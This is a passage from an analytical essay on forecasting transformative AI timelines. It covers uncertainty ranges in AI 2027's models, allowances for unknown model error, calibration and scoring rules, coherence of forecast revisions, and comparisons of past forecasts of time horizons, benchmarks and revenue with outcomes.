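To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts as if from past dates, each using only the previous five yearly changes. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the formula predicts. But because good and bad years tended to come in runs, squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, which makes typical errors about 1.4 times as large. The same correction widens the range in the AI example from 2.1–4.6 years to 1.8–5.6 years. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies showing that intervals based on a fit's residuals tend to be too narrow, so the intervals for the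 six-model line are probably too narrow as well.

Even the corrected range may be too narrow for AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K about three quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI follows that pattern, K is about two doublings instead of one, and the range in the example becomes 1.5 to 7.6 years before any correction for runs. But this extrapolates well beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about 1.2 times a year, less than half the pace of METR's trend.

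Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They chose the other 53 using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. Their forecast errors therefore probably understate the risk that progress stalls. They also assume that the average rate of improvement stays the same, so their formula leaves out disagreement about whether AI's doubling times will get shorter or longer.

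### Inputs without a range in *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic got their model ranges by simulation. Each run used randomly drawn values for most of the inputs, and the spread of the resulting dates gave the 80% range. If an input has the same value in every run, the range leaves out any uncertainty about it. The computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 found two such inputs. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart showed error bars around that figure, and in every superexponential run each doubling was exactly 10% shorter than the last.

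Of these two omissions, the one about how quickly doublings shorten was more serious. With a target of ten years of work, starting from 7.5 or 30 minutes moves the date by 4.5 months if growth is exponential, and by less than a month if it is superexponential. But if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the superexponential curve takes 51 months to reach the target instead of 37, and if each is 15% shorter, it takes 28. A rate of 15% was plausible, since the caption of a chart published with the scenario used it.

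Lifland added a range for this rate in May 2025, along with several other changes. Both models' forecasts moved later:

| Model | April 2025: median (80% range) | May 2025: median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Aug 2027 (Oct 2025 – 2039) | Feb 2029 (Apr 2026 – 2052) |
| Benchmark of AI research tasks | Dec 2028 (Dec 2025 – after 2050) | Mar 2030 (Feb 2026 – 2095) |

The time-horizon model's range started six months later than before and ended 13 years later, so it was about twice as wide. Giving the 10% figure a range moved the median by only about a month. A small shift is expected because values above and below 10% move the median in opposite directions, and the extra uncertainty mainly affects the ends of the range. Lifland listed how much each change moved the median but not how much it widened the range, so readers can't tell how much of the extra width came from giving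 ranges to inputs that previously had none.

Even if every input had a range, the interval would not cover mistakes in the code. Later in 2025 the group fixed a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of research, which moved the median another nine months, to November 2029. Together, all the corrections lowered the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Running more simulations could not have revealed the bug, because every run used the same code.

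### Allowing for mistakes nobody has found

A forecaster who publishes a model's output unchanged is acting as if the model had no undiscovered mistakes. In April 2025, the two models' medians were in 2027 and 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly to allow for unknown problems. In the AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update, Lifland was glad to have made this adjustment, because 2030 by then looked more accurate than the preferred model's December 2028.

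That verdict rested on Lifland's newer forecast, since no Superhuman Coder had arrived. Three months later, the group thought even a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone beyond automated coding, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the 2025 model's forecast was already too late, and the adjustment made it worse.

In the same summer update, the group's three forecasters handled unknown error differently. Lifland again moved the date later, but by less than before because the new model had been tested more. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

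Some of Halstead's reasons pointed towards earlier dates. Early tests suggested that AI was already about as good as human experts at judging which experiments to run, and the model's spending data were out of date and probably too low. Other reasons, such as the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI would hold back automation, pointed towards later dates. Halstead also thought that unknown factors should move the median later.

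Adjustments like these are easy to abuse. A forecaster who dislikes a model's answer can cite unknown error and return to the date they believed in before, in which case the model has contributed nothing. One safeguard is to write the adjustment as a mixture:

adjusted probability = (1 − u) × model's probability + u × probability if the model is wrong

Here u is the chance that the model is badly wrong. Halstead's figures fit a u of 20% with fallback probabilities (the chances of arrival if the model is wrong) of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. They also fit a u of one third with fallback probabilities of 40% and 60%. They don't fit any u below about 14%, because the total for 2030 would then stay above 60% even if the fallback probability were zero. Critics can challenge each of these numbers more easily than a bare change from 70% to 60%. Forecasters can also set u and the fallback probabilities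 before running the model, which prevents them from picking values to get a preferred date.

Halstead did something similar for the time between Automated Coder and TED-AI, because the model leaves out both bottlenecks and the possibility of AI speeding up the design and production of chips. To allow for bottlenecks, a quarter of the simulation runs had a minimum of six months for this step. To allow for faster chip progress, each run had a maximum chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The numbers are guesses, but anyone can change them and run the simulation again.

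Past corrections suggest roughly how large an adjustment should be. The forecast from the time-horizon model in *AI 2027* moved by 27 months within a year of publication, mostly because of mistakes and omissions its creators had not known about. An allowance of about two years would be reasonable for a new, lightly tested model of the same kind. This is based on only one model's history, and Lifland argued that the allowance should be smaller for a better-tested model. Farmer and Lafond's factor of 1.4, which covers the error from extending a trend, is based on much more data.

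A forecaster needs to justify the direction of the adjustment separately. Lifland and Halstead both took unknown factors as a reason for later dates, which is partly reasonable because a model that omits a necessary step will usually predict too early a date. But a model can also omit things that speed up progress, and one of these surprised the group in November 2026. Without a specific reason to expect delays, a forecaster who distrusts a model should assign more probability to both early and late dates and leave the median roughly where it is.

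## What calibration means for an event that happens once

A forecaster can widen an interval to allow for unknown mistakes, but only outcomes can show whether it is wide enough. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, while someone who forecasts the arrival of transformative AI will get only one and has to rely on weaker checks until then.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues define forecasters as calibrated if the events they give a probability p happen a fraction p of the time. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals have coverage of about 80%.

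A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecaster who uses only long-run averages with an ideal one who makes full use of current information. The two are equally calibrated and differ only in the information they use.

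The ideal forecaster's advantage is sharpness, which means concentrating probability on fewer outcomes. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecast, for example the width of its 80% interval, while checking calibration also requires outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

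Very wide forecasts of technology, like the rain forecast, can be calibrated but useless. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 technologies the same 80% interval for its arrival, from 2 to 60 years away, and 80 of them arrive within it. The coverage matches the stated 80%, but a government could not use the forecasts to decide which technology to prepare for first.

### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number, which is a penalty in the versions below. A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

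The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, the forecaster would do best by exaggerating and reporting 100%.

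The log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 50% scores 0.7, one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, and one who ruled it out gets an infinite penalty. When the forecast is of a date, p is the probability density at the date of arrival.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (2024) credits to Matheson and Winkler, is also suitable for dates:

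CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by date t. H(t) is 0 before the event arrives and 1 afterwards. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "has it arrived yet?" over all dates. For a point forecast, it equals the size of the error, so a single date and a distribution can be scored on the same scale.

Suppose two forecasters have bell-shaped distributions centred on the start of 2035, one with a standard deviation of 2 years and the other with 10. Their penalties are:

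| Forecast | CRPS, arrival at the start of 2035 | CRPS, arrival six years later | Log score, arrival at the start of 2035 | Log score, arrival six years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (2 years) | 0.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Wide (10 years) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The narrow forecast scores better under both rules if it is right and worse under both if it is off by six years. The log score penalizes the miss more heavily because the narrow forecast assigned almost no probability to that date.

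To apply the CRPS to forecasts of AI, the scorer has to choose a last date in advance, such as 2100, and ignore everything after it. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives, F(t) never rises above 95%. Each year after an arrival then adds at least 0.05² to the penalty, so without a last date the total is infinite.

### Where the outcomes fall

Scores rank forecasters but don't show what is wrong with their forecasts. To find out, statisticians check where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution by calculating the cumulative probability up to that outcome, called the probability integral transform (PIT). If a forecaster gave a 30% chance of arrival by the date when the event happened, the PIT is 0.3.

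A histogram of many such positions should be flat. If it is high at both ends, too many outcomes surprised the forecaster and the distributions were too narrow. If it is high in the middle, the distributions were too wide. If most positions are below 0.5, events tended to come earlier than forecast.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out that a flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for calibration. Suppose a forecaster always predicts software too late, with positions spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and medicines too early, with positions spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. If there are equal numbers of each, the combined histogram is flat even though both sets of forecasts are biased.

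### One arrival date

Transformative AI will add only one entry to this histogram. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term. If it arrives on the last day of that term, in January 2029, its position will be 0.28. A calibrated forecaster is equally likely to get 0.28, 0.5 or 0.9.

One outcome provides a little evidence about whether a forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster who gives 80% intervals might be calibrated, or might be overconfident, with intervals that contain the outcome only half the time. If the outcome falls inside the interval, that favours "calibrated" by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 62% confident that the forecaster is calibrated. If the outcome falls outside, their confidence should instead be 29%.

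Even ten independent outcomes would leave doubt about whether a forecaster is calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain six or fewer of them about 12% of the time. Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because even a hundred forecasts of the same event are scored against one outcome. Adding milestones helps only slightly more, because a single year of unexpectedly fast progress could bring forward Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI together.

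Calibration describes a forecaster's record over many questions. To judge a forecast of transformative AI, a reader has to use evidence from other questions, other periods or the forecaster's changes of mind, and each of these requires an assumption.

### Scoring nearer quantities

A reader can score a forecaster on quantities that will be known within months, such as next year's time horizon or an AI company's revenue. This assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long range. Rival growth curves often agree for a year before they separate, so a good short-range score may show only that the forecaster knew the current trend. The most useful questions are those on which forecasters with different long-range views already disagree.

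The scorer should also choose the questions before seeing the answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario partly on how much the public cared about AI, and this became the group's largest error. In a discussion of the August 2026 update, one of the forecasters relayed the argument that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so it shouldn't count in a test of timelines. Leaving it out would have made the projected dates earlier. The argument is reasonable but would be more convincing if someone had made it before the prediction failed.

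Even people who agree on which quantity to forecast may disagree about its value afterwards. Tadepalli reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said the latest model had sped up their work as much as twelvefold. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, from which Tadepalli calculated a speed-up factor of about 1.3. The figures are for different companies and comparisons, but a forecaster who had predicted that AI would double researchers' speed might look much too cautious by the first measure and too optimistic by the second.

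Many resolved questions may also amount to only a few independent tests, because one trend that moves faster than expected can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

### Testing a model on the past

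Forecasters can use outcomes from old data instead of waiting for new ones, as Epoch AI did when it tested eight growth curves. This assumes that the process behind the old data will also drive the future.

Thomas Kwa wanted to test his eight-parameter model in this way, but doubted that it was feasible because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. In his model, AI multiplies the work of human researchers, but research speeds up by less because it also depends on computing power. For example, if AI could do 2% of research tasks in some earlier year, it made research less than 1% faster, which is too small an effect to detect in a noisy estimate of algorithmic progress. Kwa's midpoint for January 2026 is 37.5% of tasks, and his inputs then imply a speed-up of about 5–18%. If AI could do 99% of tasks, research would go about 1.5 to 5 times as fast with the same staff and computing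 power.

A test on data from before 2025 could check Kwa's assumptions about computing power and software, but not the feedback from automation that distinguishes the model from a simple trend. A model could pass this test and still be badly wrong about that feedback.

This limitation is becoming less severe. The AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November 2026 was large enough to count against their August model. As automation grows, forecasters will be able to fit such models to data from 2025 and 2026 and test them on data from 2027. But if the models are right about the pace of change, there may not be many more years in which to test them.

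### Years in which nothing happened

Each year without the milestone is also an outcome. If a forecaster gave a probability F(t) of arrival by date t, the likelihood of no arrival by then is 1 − F(t). Suppose one forecaster gave a 25% chance of arrival by some date, another gave 5%, and the milestone did not arrive. The likelihoods are 0.75 and 0.95, which favours the second forecaster by 1.27 to 1. Someone who had given the two equal weight should now give the second a weight of 56%.

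The Brier scores, 0.0625 and 0.0025, make the difference look much larger, because the first forecaster's penalty is 25 times the second's. That ratio doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. It would take about 13 independent questions like this one, all with no arrival, to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

Dividing the period into years does not produce extra questions. A 25% chance over five years is the same as a 5.6% chance each year, provided the event has not already happened. Five years without the event have a likelihood of 0.944⁵, or about 0.75, the same as under the single five-year forecast.

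The three August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder show how long readers may have to wait before the outcome helps them choose between forecasts. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, although their medians were 14 months apart. If it has not arrived by then, both forecasts get a likelihood of 0.9, so the result can't help readers choose between them. If it still has not arrived by January 2030, the likelihood is 0.5 for Lifland, 0.4 for Halstead and slightly above 0.1 for Kokotajlo. That would favour Lifland over Kokotajlo by nearly 5 to 1, but over Halstead by only 1.25 to 1.

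Until the milestone arrives, this test can only favour later forecasts. Someone who says it will never happen gets a perfect score every year until it does, and then an infinite log penalty. A reader who stops scoring before then will conclude that the most sceptical forecaster was the best.

The test also assumes that outsiders would notice if transformative AI arrived inside an AI company, and that the forecast's conditions, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown, held.

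### What changes of mind can reveal

A reader can test whether a forecaster is coherent without waiting for the milestone at all. Before new evidence comes in, a coherent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards:

p(now) = E[p(later)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and thinks that next year's evidence is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If encouraging evidence would raise the probability to 50%, discouraging evidence has to lower it to 10%. A forecaster who expects to average 40% after seeing the evidence should already say 40%. Repeated moves in one direction therefore suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly.

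A coherent forecaster's revisions towards earlier and later dates don't have to be equally large or equally common. There can be many small revisions towards later dates and an occasional large one towards earlier dates. A reader of the August 2026 update noticed that Kokotajlo had lowered the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. At the time, Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. Suppose such a surprise had a 4% chance and would have raised the forecast from 23% to 50%. To keep the average at 23%, the absence of a surprise should have lowered the forecast to about 22%.

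After METR's report on Anthropic, nearly all the prominent revisions were towards earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought many were belated, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months. If so, a reader could have predicted the revisions, and the forecasters had failed the test. Tadepalli thinks people moved too far and calls their revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". But one report can give everyone good reason to revise in the same direction. To show that the forecasters were biased, a critic would need to know how they would have reacted to a report that found no acceleration.

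The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has the same 13% chance of arriving each year, which makes the median wait about five years. After a year without an arrival, the median wait is still five years, so the median date has moved a year later. The same shift happens every year until the milestone arrives, even though the forecaster is coherent.

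A forecast's median can move earlier while its probability of arrival by a particular date falls. Between April and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from about mid-2029 to early 2029 or before, while the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell. Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident, which takes probability away from both early and late dates. The revised model also included the time needed to train new AI models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

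### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts since 2018

Most forecasters leave no record of their earlier views, but the AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for artificial general intelligence, which it now equates with TED-AI. The April 2026 dates below follow from its statement that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
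|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First seven months of 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
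| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

None of these median dates has passed, so the table contains no failed forecast. Both forecasters moved their medians much earlier up to 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. In November 2026 the whole group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The large early shifts in the medians look smaller as probabilities. Kokotajlo's first two medians were reconstructed from a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, so a rise of ten percentage points moved the median by twenty years. Lifland's chance of arrival by 2036 was a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 it must have been above 50%, because his median was 2035.

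A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% at most one time in five. If it happened more often, the average later probability would be more than 10%. Lifland's rise is therefore mild evidence that the original 10% was too low, but a coherent forecaster could well see such a rise. Lifland attributed the 2022 revision to having "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks. In 2021 Lifland had also allowed for a suspicion that people who work on AI favour early dates.

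The order of the revisions is more suspicious than their size. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times by the end of 2022, then later four times by January 2026, then earlier three times by November. The direction changed only twice in eleven revisions. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes of direction would occur about 5% of the time. We would expect this pattern from someone who takes several revisions to absorb one piece of news.

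But several of the steps may be the same revision. Kokotajlo's forecast was the end of 2029 in August 2025, "around 2030" in November, and December 2030 the following January, which could be one change of mind reported with increasing precision. Part of the shift to later dates in 2025 could also be the normal effect of time passing without an arrival. A reader who notices a pattern and then calculates how unlikely it was will find something unusual in almost any short history.

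Changes of definition add to the problem. Some of Kokotajlo's early statements were about human-level machine intelligence, others about the "point of no return" or the automation of 99% of remote jobs. In August 2026 the group also began to assume explicitly that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Anyone who had been allowing for slowdowns would then forecast an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

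Lifland's record also has two changes of direction, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the two forecasters discuss the same evidence and use the same model. Their medians still differ, though. They were 31 years apart in 2021, three in April 2025 and about four a year later. When a reader pointed this out in August, both found it concerning. Two people who agree on what the evidence means should each expect new evidence to bring the other's forecast closer to their own. A lasting gap suggests that they interpret the evidence differently or that none of it yet bears on their main disagreement.

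A reader of the April 2026 update asked the group to show how its whole distributions had changed over time, not just the medians. That would allow a proper test on fixed events, but the test would still need many more revisions. Suppose a slow-to-react forecaster's next revision is in the same direction as the last one 70% of the time. A reader would need about 37 pairs of successive revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a coherent forecaster. The group plans to publish four updates a year, so that would take more than nine years. According to its August forecasts, Automated Coder will probably have arrived before then.

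## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with outcomes

No forecast of transformative AI has reached its target date yet, but forecasts of time horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue over periods of one to three years can already be checked. Most of these came from crowds or individuals. The growth curves behind *AI 2027* are the closest to a weighted ensemble that can now be compared with measurements.

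### The three curves from March 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic started their superexponential, exponential and subexponential curves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The table compares the curves with the highest 80% horizon that METR had measured for any model released by each date. METR changed its task set in January 2026, so some dates have two measurements. All values are in minutes.

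| Date and record-setting model | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential | Measured, old tasks | Measured, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 33 | 32 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| November 2025 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on old tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on new) | 54 | 51 | 49 | 32 | 43 |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95 | 82 | 74 | – | 70 |
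| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 141 | 111 | 95 | – | 186 |

On the old tasks, progress was slower than all three curves. The November 2025 record was about two thirds of a doubling below the exponential curve.

This result reverses on the new tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on them is 10 minutes instead of 15, so a fair comparison lowers every prediction by a third. The fastest curve then predicts 36 minutes for November 2025, 63 for February 2026 and 94 for April. The measured horizons were all longer, at 43, 70 and 186 minutes.

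But this comparison depends heavily on the curves' starting point, a single noisy measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the curves start from o3 instead, which had a horizon of 24 minutes on the new tasks in April 2025, they give 103 to 125 minutes for February 2026, well above METR's measurement of 70. For April 2026, the superexponential curve gives 185 minutes, almost exactly the measured value. Switching the starting model to o3 roughly doubles the exponential curve's April prediction, from 74 minutes to 152, while the fastest and slowest curves differ by a factor of only 1.5.

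There are two further reasons for caution. The curves start between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so the first doubling was probably easier than the later ones. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent 50% horizons. If the November 2025 80% horizon was also 20% too high, its corrected value lies among the curves, though Mythos Preview's 80% horizon stays far above them.

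The measurements therefore give little reason to move weight from one curve shape to another, but they are more informative about the pace. The record doubled every 3.1 months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 4.1 months counting from o3, both faster than the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. Their 80% range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, contains both figures. On the exponential curve, however, that range allows any horizon from 41 minutes to 9 hours in April 2026, so the outcome was unlikely to fall outside it.

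Readers who relied on the chart published with *AI 2027* judged the forecast more harshly. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the chart's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of the year, and could not see how any model would get there. The best model released in 2025, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of 55 minutes.

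According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the line on the chart contained an error and did not match the model's central trajectory. In February 2026 they found that the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the chart.

### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario. A prediction on schedule scores 100%, and one coming true half as fast scores 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. This grading tests one storyline by a small team, not the probabilities the team gave to faster and slower ones.

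That average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

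The grade for AI's effect on software research was low for a different reason. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year only about matched its original estimate for the start of the scenario. No outside measurement confirmed either figure.

The result also depended on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% after grouping the predictions into categories, which stops a topic with many predictions from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

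In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%. By then it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It had also left out a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power because it had too little data. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it removed the missed SWE-bench prediction, one of the scenario's clearest failures. The range reflects different choices of metrics and averaging methods, and the project did not state a probability that it contains the true pace.

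Some predictions don't fit on this scale. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. It was more accurate about the gap between the countries. It predicted that China would be about six months behind, and the gap was roughly seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was already speeding up AI progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months after that. In August, AI's effect on software research had been among the measures furthest behind schedule. The two assessments can differ so much because the earlier one averages many metrics, while the later one uses a single metric closely tied to the scenario's main argument. That metric is also much harder to measure. The estimate comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic,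 and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

The largest one-year test of crowd forecasts is a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

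| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
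| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, but it was easier than it looks. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the organizers added this result to the survey several weeks after it opened. Forecasters who saw the update had to predict only the last 17 percentage points of a 39-point rise.

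Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis, which doubled the forecast error.

The forecasters who explained their Cybench answers gave two main reasons for expecting less progress than occurred. They thought the benchmark was hard, often without extending its past trend, and they expected companies to avoid publicizing high scores on hacking tasks. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench, reasoning that companies trained their models specifically for it and that scores usually rise quickly from the level already reached. Epoch AI accepts these arguments about SWE-bench and can't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

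The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By December the three companies' total was probably about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling that total would have given $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold, so most of the error would have remained even with the right starting figure.

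The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast of a rise was 60% for the cybersecurity rating, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but the difference means little with only three related questions.

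Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore did not show which group had the better long-range view. The AI Digest has since launched a 2026 edition of the survey, and its year-end questions are still open.

### Individual forecasts of the time horizon

Cotra's individual forecast of January 14, 2026 gave a median of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a central 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

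Claude Opus 4.6 had by then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, with ten months of the year left. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the results behind it were striking. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

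Cotra also doubted that very long tasks were as hard as their length suggested. A month-long project is easier to divide among a team than an hour of debugging. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that can do 80-hour tasks might complete them by dividing the work among themselves. The time horizon, which counts the hours one person would need, could then grow superexponentially. Cotra thought dividing the work would only partly succeed, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Cotra's new guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

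Faisal reported a working week, about 40 hours, in November. The January median was about 0.7 doublings too low, and the outcome is at the very top of Cotra's range. With less than a month to go, the March guess is still at least 1.3 doublings too high. Neither comparison is exact, because Kinniment and colleagues had changed METR's task set again.

Most of the January error may have come from the data available at the time. On METR's old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gives about 25 hours, close to Cotra's median. Fifteen days after the forecast, METR published results on its new tasks, which put the horizon at 320 minutes and the doubling time at 131 days. With those figures, the same calculation gives about 43 hours.

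A small research team underestimated a related trend by much more. It measured the time horizon of AI models on tasks done without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team made a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

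A year earlier, some people had expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly compelling arguments that companies would scale up reinforcement learning and reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt had taken the eight-hour outcome seriously as a possibility, but it was not a median forecast, so this miss counts for less than Cotra's. METR first measured a horizon of more than eight hours for a model released in February 2026.

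### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on the risks in question and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

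| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
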